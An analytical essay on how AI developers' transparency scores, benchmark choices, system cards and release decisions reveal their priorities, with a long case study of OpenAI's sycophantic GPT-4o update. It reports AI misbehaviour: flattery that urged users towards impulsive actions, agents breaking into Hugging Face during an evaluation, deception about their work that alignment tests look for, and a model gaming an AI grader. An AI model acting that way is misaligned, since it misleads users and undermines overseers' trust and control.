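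Quarterly averages depend partly on which developers released models that quarter, so comparing a developer with its own past is more informative. Meta published detailed bias results with OPT, an early language model, and with the first two generations of its Llama models. With its most recent release in the sample, it mentioned bias evaluations only vaguely. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

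The researchers distinguish subjects that are hard to measure from subjects that developers have stopped reporting. They place privacy and labour conditions in the first group, because reliable methods are lacking. One interviewee called designing new methods "incredibly time consuming", and another said there were too few researchers to do it. Environmental impact belongs in the second group. Developers used to report it, so they evidently had the means to measure it and must have stopped for some other reason.

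Interviewees had explanations for that change. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said that bias got reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that companies played it down in the current political climate.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developer AI21 Labs disclosed its model's electricity use (between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours), computing power and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of the three in 2025.

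When a developer stops publishing information it used to disclose, that is good evidence that its priorities or incentives have changed, but not of what replaced the old priority. For example, a developer might stop publishing a model's energy use to keep rivals from estimating roughly how much computing went into it, and still care about the climate as much as before. Whatever its reason, the developer has put something else ahead of informing the public.

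The classification of labour conditions is less convincing. A developer can find out how many people its contractors employ, in which countries and at what pay, even if the psychological effect of moderating violent material may be difficult to measure. Much of the information on labour conditions is probably missing because developers chose not to ask for it or not to publish it.

### Transparency scores and shared benchmarks

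The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers mostly from American universities, scores large developers out of 100 for disclosing particular facts about how they build, test and distribute their main model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023, the index's first year, to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed many of the 100 questions, adding some on how developers acquire data and monitor use. They also scored a different group of companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024 every company submitted a report on itself, but in 2025 the researchers themselves had to collect the information on six of the thirteen companies.

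The differences between companies are more useful, because all of them faced the new questions. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions alone would not explain why Meta lost so much more than Google. Mistral's fall is weaker evidence, because Mistral was one of the six companies that did not submit a report.

Commercial incentives probably explain part of the pattern. The three highest scorers (IBM with 95, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand documentation before they buy. The index also covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

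They found that developers usually disclose many evaluations but explain too little for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, outsiders can't rule out that a high score came from test answers in the training data.

Benchmarks are standard tests that anyone can apply to any model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers publish results on the same benchmarks of ability, such as SWE-bench Verified for programming. Few publish results on benchmarks of safety, fairness or truthfulness, such as BBQ, which tests for social bias, or HarmBench, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests. Among seven leading models, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine such benchmarks the index tracks.

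The blanks show that developers help outsiders compare models by ability more than by safety. A developer probably gains more customers by ranking first in programming than by ranking first in fairness. Stanford HAI points out that the blanks do not prove neglect, since developers also run internal tests that they do not report in a comparable form.

### Six developers compared

The next table combines these sources for six developers. The social impact scores are Reuel and colleagues' averages for reports issued with models up to the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark counts come from Stanford HAI and cover GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

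| Developer | Average detail on social impact (0–3) | Most detailed subject | Subjects absent from every report | Ability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 1.30 | Bias and sensitive content (2.0 each) | None | 8 | 0 |
| Meta | 1.18 | Environmental costs (2.75) | Labour conditions | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | Financial costs (1.4) | Labour conditions | 6 | 0 |
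| OpenAI | 0.74 | Bias (1.47) | None | 8 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | Sensitive content (1.33) | Environmental costs, labour conditions | 8 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | None | All seven | 0 | 0 |

The two measures rank Google and Anthropic in opposite orders. Google's average for social impact covers 15 models from several years, some released before its reporting declined, while the benchmark count covers one recent model. Anyone who used only one measure could confidently draw the wrong conclusion about either company.

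These choices only partly match the developers' missions. OpenAI aims to benefit all of humanity, and it reported on whether its models work equally well for different groups, but it seldom gave much detail (its average was 1.18). Google, which promises to build AI responsibly, gave the most detail of the six. Anthropic published nothing on environmental impacts, which are partly a long-term problem, although its mission refers to humanity's long-term benefit.

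Meta's mission is about human connection, which none of the seven subjects covers. Stanford HAI describes a relevant test called INTIMA, a set of 368 prompts that researchers use to check whether a chatbot encourages people to treat it as a companion or directs them back to other people. A developer whose main aim was human connection would have good reason to publish results from a test like this.

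xAI says that it wants to understand the universe, but Grok 4.1 has no reported results even on the ability benchmarks in the table, some of which test advanced mathematics and science. Its silence on social impact therefore looks like part of a general reluctance to publish in the usual formats, and is weaker evidence of indifference to harm than it would be if xAI reported everything else. Still, sensitive content was a known problem for the company. In July 2025, after an update that relaxed its filters, Grok produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler, and xAI temporarily suspended its text replies.

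DeepSeek gave more detail on financial costs than any of the other five. This fits the interviewee's remark about product adoption, since low prices are one of DeepSeek's selling points.

### Tests for catastrophic risks

Anthropic's low average for social impact is a poor guide to how much it tests overall. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a research organisation that measures what advanced models can do, because those evaluations deal with dangers such as biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI put much of their effort into evaluations of this kind.

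Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and the risk that the model pursues its own aims. It also covers child safety, mental health, elections, bias and political even-handedness. This range is much wider than the seven subjects in the 2025 study, although the card's summary lists no tests on energy or labour.

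Some of the results affected the terms of release. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for the earlier models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Because the model is skilled at hacking, Anthropic also chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic was still trying to reduce how often its filters block harmless requests, but for the time being it accepted more inconvenience for honest users in return for less risk of misuse.

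OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Before the launch, OpenAI had said that a group of testers would get access to advanced cybersecurity work first, followed by a wider programme for defenders.

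In both cases the developer responded to a worrying result by adding safeguards or restricting access, and still released the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A "launch-blocking" test of this kind may stop only an unprotected launch. Responding this way is still evidence of a priority, since safeguards cost money and annoy some customers, but it is weaker evidence than cancelling a release.

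How much tests constrain a developer depends on who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then relies on an overall impression. In one exercise, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model remained below its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what number would have reversed the conclusion.

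Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about the automation of AI research. In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had treated a sustained, AI-driven doubling of its pace of development as the sign to watch for, and said its internal measures did not show one. By November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, the decision shows more about who gets the benefit of the doubt than about the test, and Anthropic gave it to its own model.

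### What outside testers can add

A developer takes a risk when it lets outsiders test a model before release, because it has less control over what they find. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two such testers, Frontier Design and METR.

How much independence an outside evaluation adds depends on its terms. METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, with access over 10 business days and five tasks. It asked whether AI was already dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, or would do so once staff used the new model. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

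METR also said that it did not try to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess the model's alignment. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its conclusion about AI research. This is compatible with METR's account, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that METR had checked Anthropic's decision.

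The access Anthropic gave is still some evidence about its values, because it gave a critic a chance to embarrass the company just before a launch. Many developers give nobody that chance, and Wan and colleagues found that only some of the companies they scored let third parties assess models before release. A longer period of access and a summary that the developer could not edit would be stronger evidence.

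### Choosing a flattering benchmark

Developers can also improve their results by making many attempts and reporting the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer. The votes produce a public ranking, which developers often quote when they launch a model.

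The study found that the site let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed the study's conclusions and said that all developers were welcome to submit more models.

The more variants a developer tests, the more the best score tends to overstate a model's quality. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each one's score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The best score will be about 20 points too high on average, whereas the score of a single variant would be right on average. If the developer publishes only the top score, readers cannot tell how much of it is due to luck.

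Testing many variants is a normal part of product development and need not be intended to mislead anyone. It becomes evidence about a developer's priorities when the developer announces the best score without saying how many variants it tried, which suggests that it valued a high rank more than an accurate impression. Testing 27 variants also shows how much effort a developer was willing to put into pleasing voters. A similar number of attempts to reduce a safety problem would show a different priority, but outsiders rarely learn how many attempts developers make at either.

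### Results that embarrass the developer

Readers can usually trust an unflattering result more than a flattering one, because a developer has little reason to invent it. An admission is most damaging when it concerns a model the developer is about to sell, since it may put customers off. Anthropic made such admissions about Opus 5.5. In tests of the model as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about tracking people and running influence campaigns. The agent tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, so the system customers use is safer than these results suggest.

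An announcement can present the same facts differently. On the day Anthropic published the low refusal rate, the safety summary in its launch post began with the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. The post acknowledged that the testing had limits and directed readers to the system card for details. Anthropic evidently wanted the bad result on record but did not open the summary with it.

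A developer can also disclose a fault without acting on it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the low refusal rate, presumably because it thought its other safeguards were enough. An observer who wants to know how much weight Anthropic gives to malicious use should look at those safeguards and at what happened after the launch, and give the admission only modest credit.

### What silence can mean

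A developer that cares about a subject may still have good reason to leave it out of a system card. There may be no valid test for it, or outsiders may already be testing it better than the developer could. With the data from Reuel and colleagues, readers can check both explanations for each subject.

| Subject | Developers' reports with nothing on it | Evaluations by third parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
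| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 |
| Bias | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Labour conditions | 92% | 0 |

Third parties produced 465 evaluations of bias, most of them detailed, yet one interviewee said that bias depends so much on context that "there are no evals" for it. The interviewee may have meant that none of these evaluations is valid for a general-purpose model. Stanford HAI gives this view some support, noting that a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital. But a developer that rejects the existing tests could explain why. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether it has a scientific objection to them or is not interested in testing for bias.

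The argument that outsiders are better testers is fairly strong for sensitive content, bias and unequal performance. Anyone with access to a model can test for these, and an independent tester has less reason to hide a bad result. A developer might sensibly leave these tests to outsiders and spend its own time on dangers that take secret information or expert staff to test for.

Most outside evaluations, however, come after a model is in use, so they cannot stop its launch. Outside evaluators also focus on popular models, so less popular ones get little scrutiny from anyone. A developer that relies on outsiders therefore accepts that it will learn about some harms from the public. If it considered a subject urgent, it would probably want to know earlier.

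How easily outsiders can measure a model's environmental costs depends partly on the developer. Third parties made 18 evaluations of these costs for Google's models and none for Anthropic's. Google lets people download some of its models and measure the electricity they use, while Anthropic offers its models only through its own services and partners. Even for open models, outsiders often lack information about training. One interviewee said some cloud providers will not reveal a data centre's postcode, which makes it hard to work out the emissions.

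Labour conditions are the clearest case, because third parties produced no evaluations of them. Outsiders cannot learn who labelled a model's data, or on what terms, by questioning the model. Only the developer and its contractors have that information, and 171 of the 186 reports did not mention it.

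## What did the release of a flattering GPT-4o in April 2025 show?

Outsiders can often find out a test's result, or that nobody ran the test, but they seldom learn how managers interpreted the results in the days before a launch. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is an exception, because OpenAI explained its decision afterwards and employees later told reporters more.

On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Many users soon complained that the new version praised whatever they wrote. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" as a business, the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

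Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or the users' interests. OpenAI wrote in its 2 May postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The other main source is a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs.

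### How OpenAI trained and checked an update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. In the last stage of training for such an update, the model writes answers to many prompts, reward signals rate each answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Each signal has a numerical weight, so OpenAI had explicitly set how much each aim counted relative to the others, although the postmortem does not give the numbers.

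Small changes in these weights can change which answer training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.62. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64. Training can therefore start to produce flattery even if nobody chose it.

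The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before a launch, OpenAI put each candidate through several kinds of checks. The table combines OpenAI's description of those checks with what the Times reported about this update.

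| Check | What it covered | Could it stop a launch? | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations, using fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | At managers' discretion | Generally good |
| Spot checks by experts, known as "vibe checks" | How the model comes across in conversation | At managers' discretion | Slightly "off" |
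| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Yes | Among the best candidates |
| Tests of hallucination (invented facts) and deception | Whether the model misleads people | Mostly not; OpenAI used them to track progress | Not published |
| A/B test, which gives versions to different users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | At managers' discretion | Users liked it |

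OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. But its launch-blocking tests focused mostly on malicious users, and sycophancy harms users who mean no harm and may enjoy the conversation. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

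### The decision to launch

Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did a vibe check of HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. Managers then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", as OpenAI put it. They launched it because of the positive signals from users, which the company later called the wrong decision. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was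 letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

Candidates with poor safety scores never reached the A/B test, so OpenAI put safety before popularity for the harms it measured. It then chose among the remaining candidates by popularity, which it weighted above the judgement of the people it employed to notice problems of this kind.

It is less clear how much the managers knew, because the two accounts differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test reports. But if the managers saw the discussion, they overruled a specific warning about a fault that violated their own Model Spec, and the decision looks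 much worse.

OpenAI and the Times also described the favorable test results differently. OpenAI emphasized that users liked the model and listed "usage patterns" only as one of the things an A/B test measures. The Times revealed the daily return rate. A company that wants to help people could reasonably ask whether they like the answers, but whether they return the next day affects revenue more directly.

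This decision shows that OpenAI's managers trusted a measurement over an expert's judgement when the two disagreed. It does not show that OpenAI was indifferent to the harm. The company had expected what it called a "fairly subtle update", so its managers may have thought they were weighing a clear gain against a vague and minor worry.

### A guess from outside

Nathan Lambert, who builds openly documented models at the Allen Institute for AI, drew conclusions about OpenAI's priorities before any of this was public. He wrote his Interconnects essay *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* within days of the launch, when his evidence was little more than some social media posts and a few lines of release notes. In the notes, OpenAI mentioned better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in guiding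 conversations.

Lambert looked for a priority stack, a ranked list of what a company cares about, which becomes visible when the company has to trade one priority against another. He suggested that GPT-4o's general ability had probably not changed much, while internal measures "such as user retention" had improved notably. He concluded that ChatGPT as a product was OpenAI's top priority, based on the thin documentation and a remark that this was the quickest update yet to the main GPT-4o line. He thought transparency and safety were moving down the list in favour of growth.

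Lambert's guess about retention was right. Employees later confirmed that users returned more often with HH, and that the return rate had become an important measure by April. OpenAI also conceded that it had not announced the update proactively and had said too little about the changes in its release notes. It said it had expected the update to be minor, an explanation that is more innocent than Lambert's but fits the same facts.

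His conclusion about safety holds up less well. OpenAI did not skip its safety tests to launch faster, and HH was among the candidates that did best on them, but the tests did not treat flattery as a safety problem. A company can make safety a high priority and still define it too narrowly, and nobody could have told from the release notes that this was the problem.

One launch also could not show that safety was becoming a lower priority. Lambert needed, for comparison, an earlier case in which OpenAI had held back a popular model because testers disliked its manner, and the essay does not offer one. OpenAI had begun moving towards product measures well before 2025. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 and that this was controversial among staff at the time.

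Implicit weights also describe this case better than a stack, which is too rigid. A gain in approval outweighed a vague worry on 24 April, but not a flood of public complaints three days later. If growth simply ranked above everything else, OpenAI would have kept HH, unless it expected the complaints to drive away more users than the flattery attracted.

### Three explanations and their predictions

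At least three explanations fit the launch. More than one could be true, but they lead to different expectations about what OpenAI would do once it learned of the problem.

- **OpenAI wanted engagement.** It needed people to use ChatGPT more, and flattery worked. In that case it should remove flattery that embarrasses it, tolerate milder forms that keep people coming back, and make its models warmer again whenever growth slows.
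- **User approval was an honest but poor proxy.** OpenAI wanted to help people and took their approval as a sign that it had. It should then look for a better measure and accept some loss of popularity where the two conflict.
- **The process had a blind spot.** Nobody had built the right test, so the managers had nothing solid to set against the A/B results. With a test in place, the problem should largely disappear, and a bad result should stop a launch.

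OpenAI's statements support the last two. OpenAI said in its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A spokesperson later told the Times that OpenAI watches whether people return because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harms anyone, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it does make a high return rate poor evidence of benefit.

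A blind spot would explain the missing test, but not why managers chose to launch even though testers had noticed a problem without that test. The test was also still missing years after researchers first described the risk in 2021, which suggests that other work had been more urgent.

An early indication came when OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

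OpenAI therefore knowingly accepted milder sycophancy in exchange for a more capable model, though it could have fixed the problem by returning to an older version. It did adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but it acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that such changes have less effect than further training.

The harm from that choice is hard to establish. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases were not limited to HH, which was in use for only a few days, and nobody can say how many would have happened with a less agreeable model. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so in April it knew little about the scale of the problem.

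### What became of the promise to block launches

In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. A model trained against such a score should do well on a similar test, so the figures from real conversations are more convincing. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% for paying users.

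OpenAI found a more direct measure and trained on it, which is the best evidence that it had used approval in good faith as a proxy, though a poor one. This training also counts against the view that OpenAI was purely pursuing engagement, because some users found GPT-5 cold.

In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis to its standard safety tests. The next table gives the scores of its faster "Instant" models on difficult conversations of both kinds. A higher score means the model more often avoided answers that OpenAI's policies forbid.

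| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 version | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 version | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 0.995 | 0.938 |

The October update, which OpenAI made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, was a large improvement. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational, then did worse than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance and mental health. In A/B tests, it also appeared to do worse on emotional reliance but better on mental health, though neither result had much statistical confidence. OpenAI disclosed these results in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), said it was investigating, and released the model.

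In October, Turley had declared a "Code Orange" to all staff, writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A month later, OpenAI released a warmer model with slightly worse scores, as the engagement explanation predicts. However, OpenAI also had a much safer model by then than in April, so it could argue that it had room to make ChatGPT friendlier. Because commercial pressure and the model's safety had both increased, the release cannot show which mattered more.

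It is also uncertain whether the release broke the promise, because OpenAI never said how bad a result had to be to stop a launch. GPT-5.1 Instant was still far better than the August model. In December, OpenAI reported that the GPT-5.2 models had improved especially in these areas. Both models did improve on mental health, and the slower "Thinking" model's emotional reliance score rose from 0.785 to 0.955, but the Instant model's reliance score fell slightly further.

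Later launches suggest that scoring below the previous model does not by itself stop a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports lower scores than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm (0.895, down from 0.923) and disallowed sexual content (0.866, down from 0.926). OpenAI relied on extra safeguards for sexual content. For self-harm, it pointed out that undesirable answers had not increased in trials with real users. As with GPT-4o, a good result with users helped a model get released despite a worrying test result. But OpenAI was now counting bad answers in those trials, which is a much better use of them than counting how many people were pleased.

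OpenAI's testing became more demanding too. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI simulated long conversations in which a difficult user reacts to what the model says, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. On this test, the emotional reliance score improved from 0.952 to 0.992. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also reported hallucination results, measured on questions where errors would be especially harmful and on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes.

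Sycophancy itself became harder to track. The cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant include no score for it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading for it among the main sections on safety, health, hallucination and alignment. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy without publishing the score. Its published scores for emotional reliance are no substitute, because a model can discourage dependence and still praise people's bad business plans. Without a published series of sycophancy scores, outsiders cannot check whether the gain made with GPT-5 has lasted.

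By September 2026, some behaviour tests could block a model's use or release. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment evaluations before its own staff could use the model, and Reuters reported later that month that the company had shelved a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. OpenAI had tightened its rules after its agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. These tests mainly check whether agents ignore restrictions or deceive people about their work, so they do more to fulfil the promise on deception than the one on personality.

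OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November despite a different problem with its manner. Announcing the model, Altman admitted that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Mowshowitz complained that the new model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. If so, OpenAI had run into the problem of April 2025 again, this time with a model that pleased an AI grader rather than the user.

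### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to shut down GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Altman said that paying customers could keep it. He added that OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

OpenAI therefore restored a model that its own tests had just shown to be nearly three times as sycophantic as the replacement. The decision fits the engagement explanation well, because it kept paying customers who might have left. It can also be defended as good for those customers. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, others were attached to it, and a psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez compared losing it to losing a relationship. Offering a model to people who ask for it also exposes far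 fewer users to its sycophancy than making it the default.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the company said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

That 0.1% understates the demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and paying users had to select it. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated the number at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times had reported hundreds of millions, which would make the number several times higher. Even so, OpenAI had much less to lose by retiring the model in February than it would have had in August, so the retirement is correspondingly weak evidence that the company had come to give safety more weight. OpenAI did not give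 sycophancy as a reason, and outside developers could still use GPT-4o through its API.

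## What do decisions to release, delay or withhold a model show?

OpenAI gave up little by retiring GPT-4o in February 2026. Developers usually give up more when they delay or restrict a new model. A developer that holds back a finished model for a month loses a month of sales, and a rival may launch first and win the customers. A developer that limits who can use a model loses the revenue from everyone it turns away. Decisions about release dates and access terms therefore require a developer to weigh money and competitive position directly against its other aims.

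As with the EPA's decisions, the options the developer rejected and what it gave up by its choice matter most. Its stated reason is also useful, mainly because its later conduct can contradict that reason.

### Launches without a system card

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family of models without a system card. It said the models beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, especially in programming. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card.

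OpenAI could have published a short card or delayed the launch until a full one was ready. Either would probably have taken days rather than months, so for this model it valued documentation less than avoiding a short delay. Its reason has some merit, since a model only slightly more capable than those already on sale adds little new risk. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as a frontier model, and readers would have needed a card to check that judgement.

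Google had done something similar a few weeks earlier. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available in late March 2025 and didn't publish a model card until mid-April. Google explained the delay by saying the release was still experimental, but people could already use the model, and calling it experimental did not reduce their exposure to its risks.

In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. If so, the number of days is a poor measure of thoroughness. But some dangers appear only after long testing. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

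By late 2026, OpenAI was publishing its system cards on launch day. The card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September, the day of the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the release date given in Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). The card covers both the flagship and Sol, the cheaper model for everyday work. Publishing a card on launch day still gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand, and it does not show how long the testers had.

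### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model that it was not making generally available. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never done this before.

Claude Mythos Preview was extremely good at hacking. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and a panel of experts grade developers, summarises Anthropic's findings. The model discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

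Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. It could instead have sold the model to everyone with its existing safeguards, or kept it secret until it had better ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the limited release unusual. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial guide, the group consisted of 12 founding organisations and about 40 vetted operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. In a statement quoted by WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, it said its eventual goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale".

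Restricting Mythos Preview to about fifty partner organisations probably cost Anthropic a lot of money, though prices allow only a rough estimate. Partners paid $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it wrote, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7. By September, Anthropic was selling a later model of this class to the public for $10 and $50, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. If Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone at that lower price, partners paying the full rate would have had to use it 40% as much as the whole public to bring in the same revenue. So few organisations are unlikely to have used it that much.

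This estimate assumes that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve everyone. If it did not, it would have had to ration the model anyway, and selling scarce capacity to a few customers at two and a half times the price makes commercial sense. The restriction would then have cost Anthropic nothing and would be poor evidence of concern for safety.

Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, on 9 June. In version 5.1, Fable refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or redirects them to an Opus model. Mythos, the form of the model for approved organisations, is more permissive.

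### Safety or sales?

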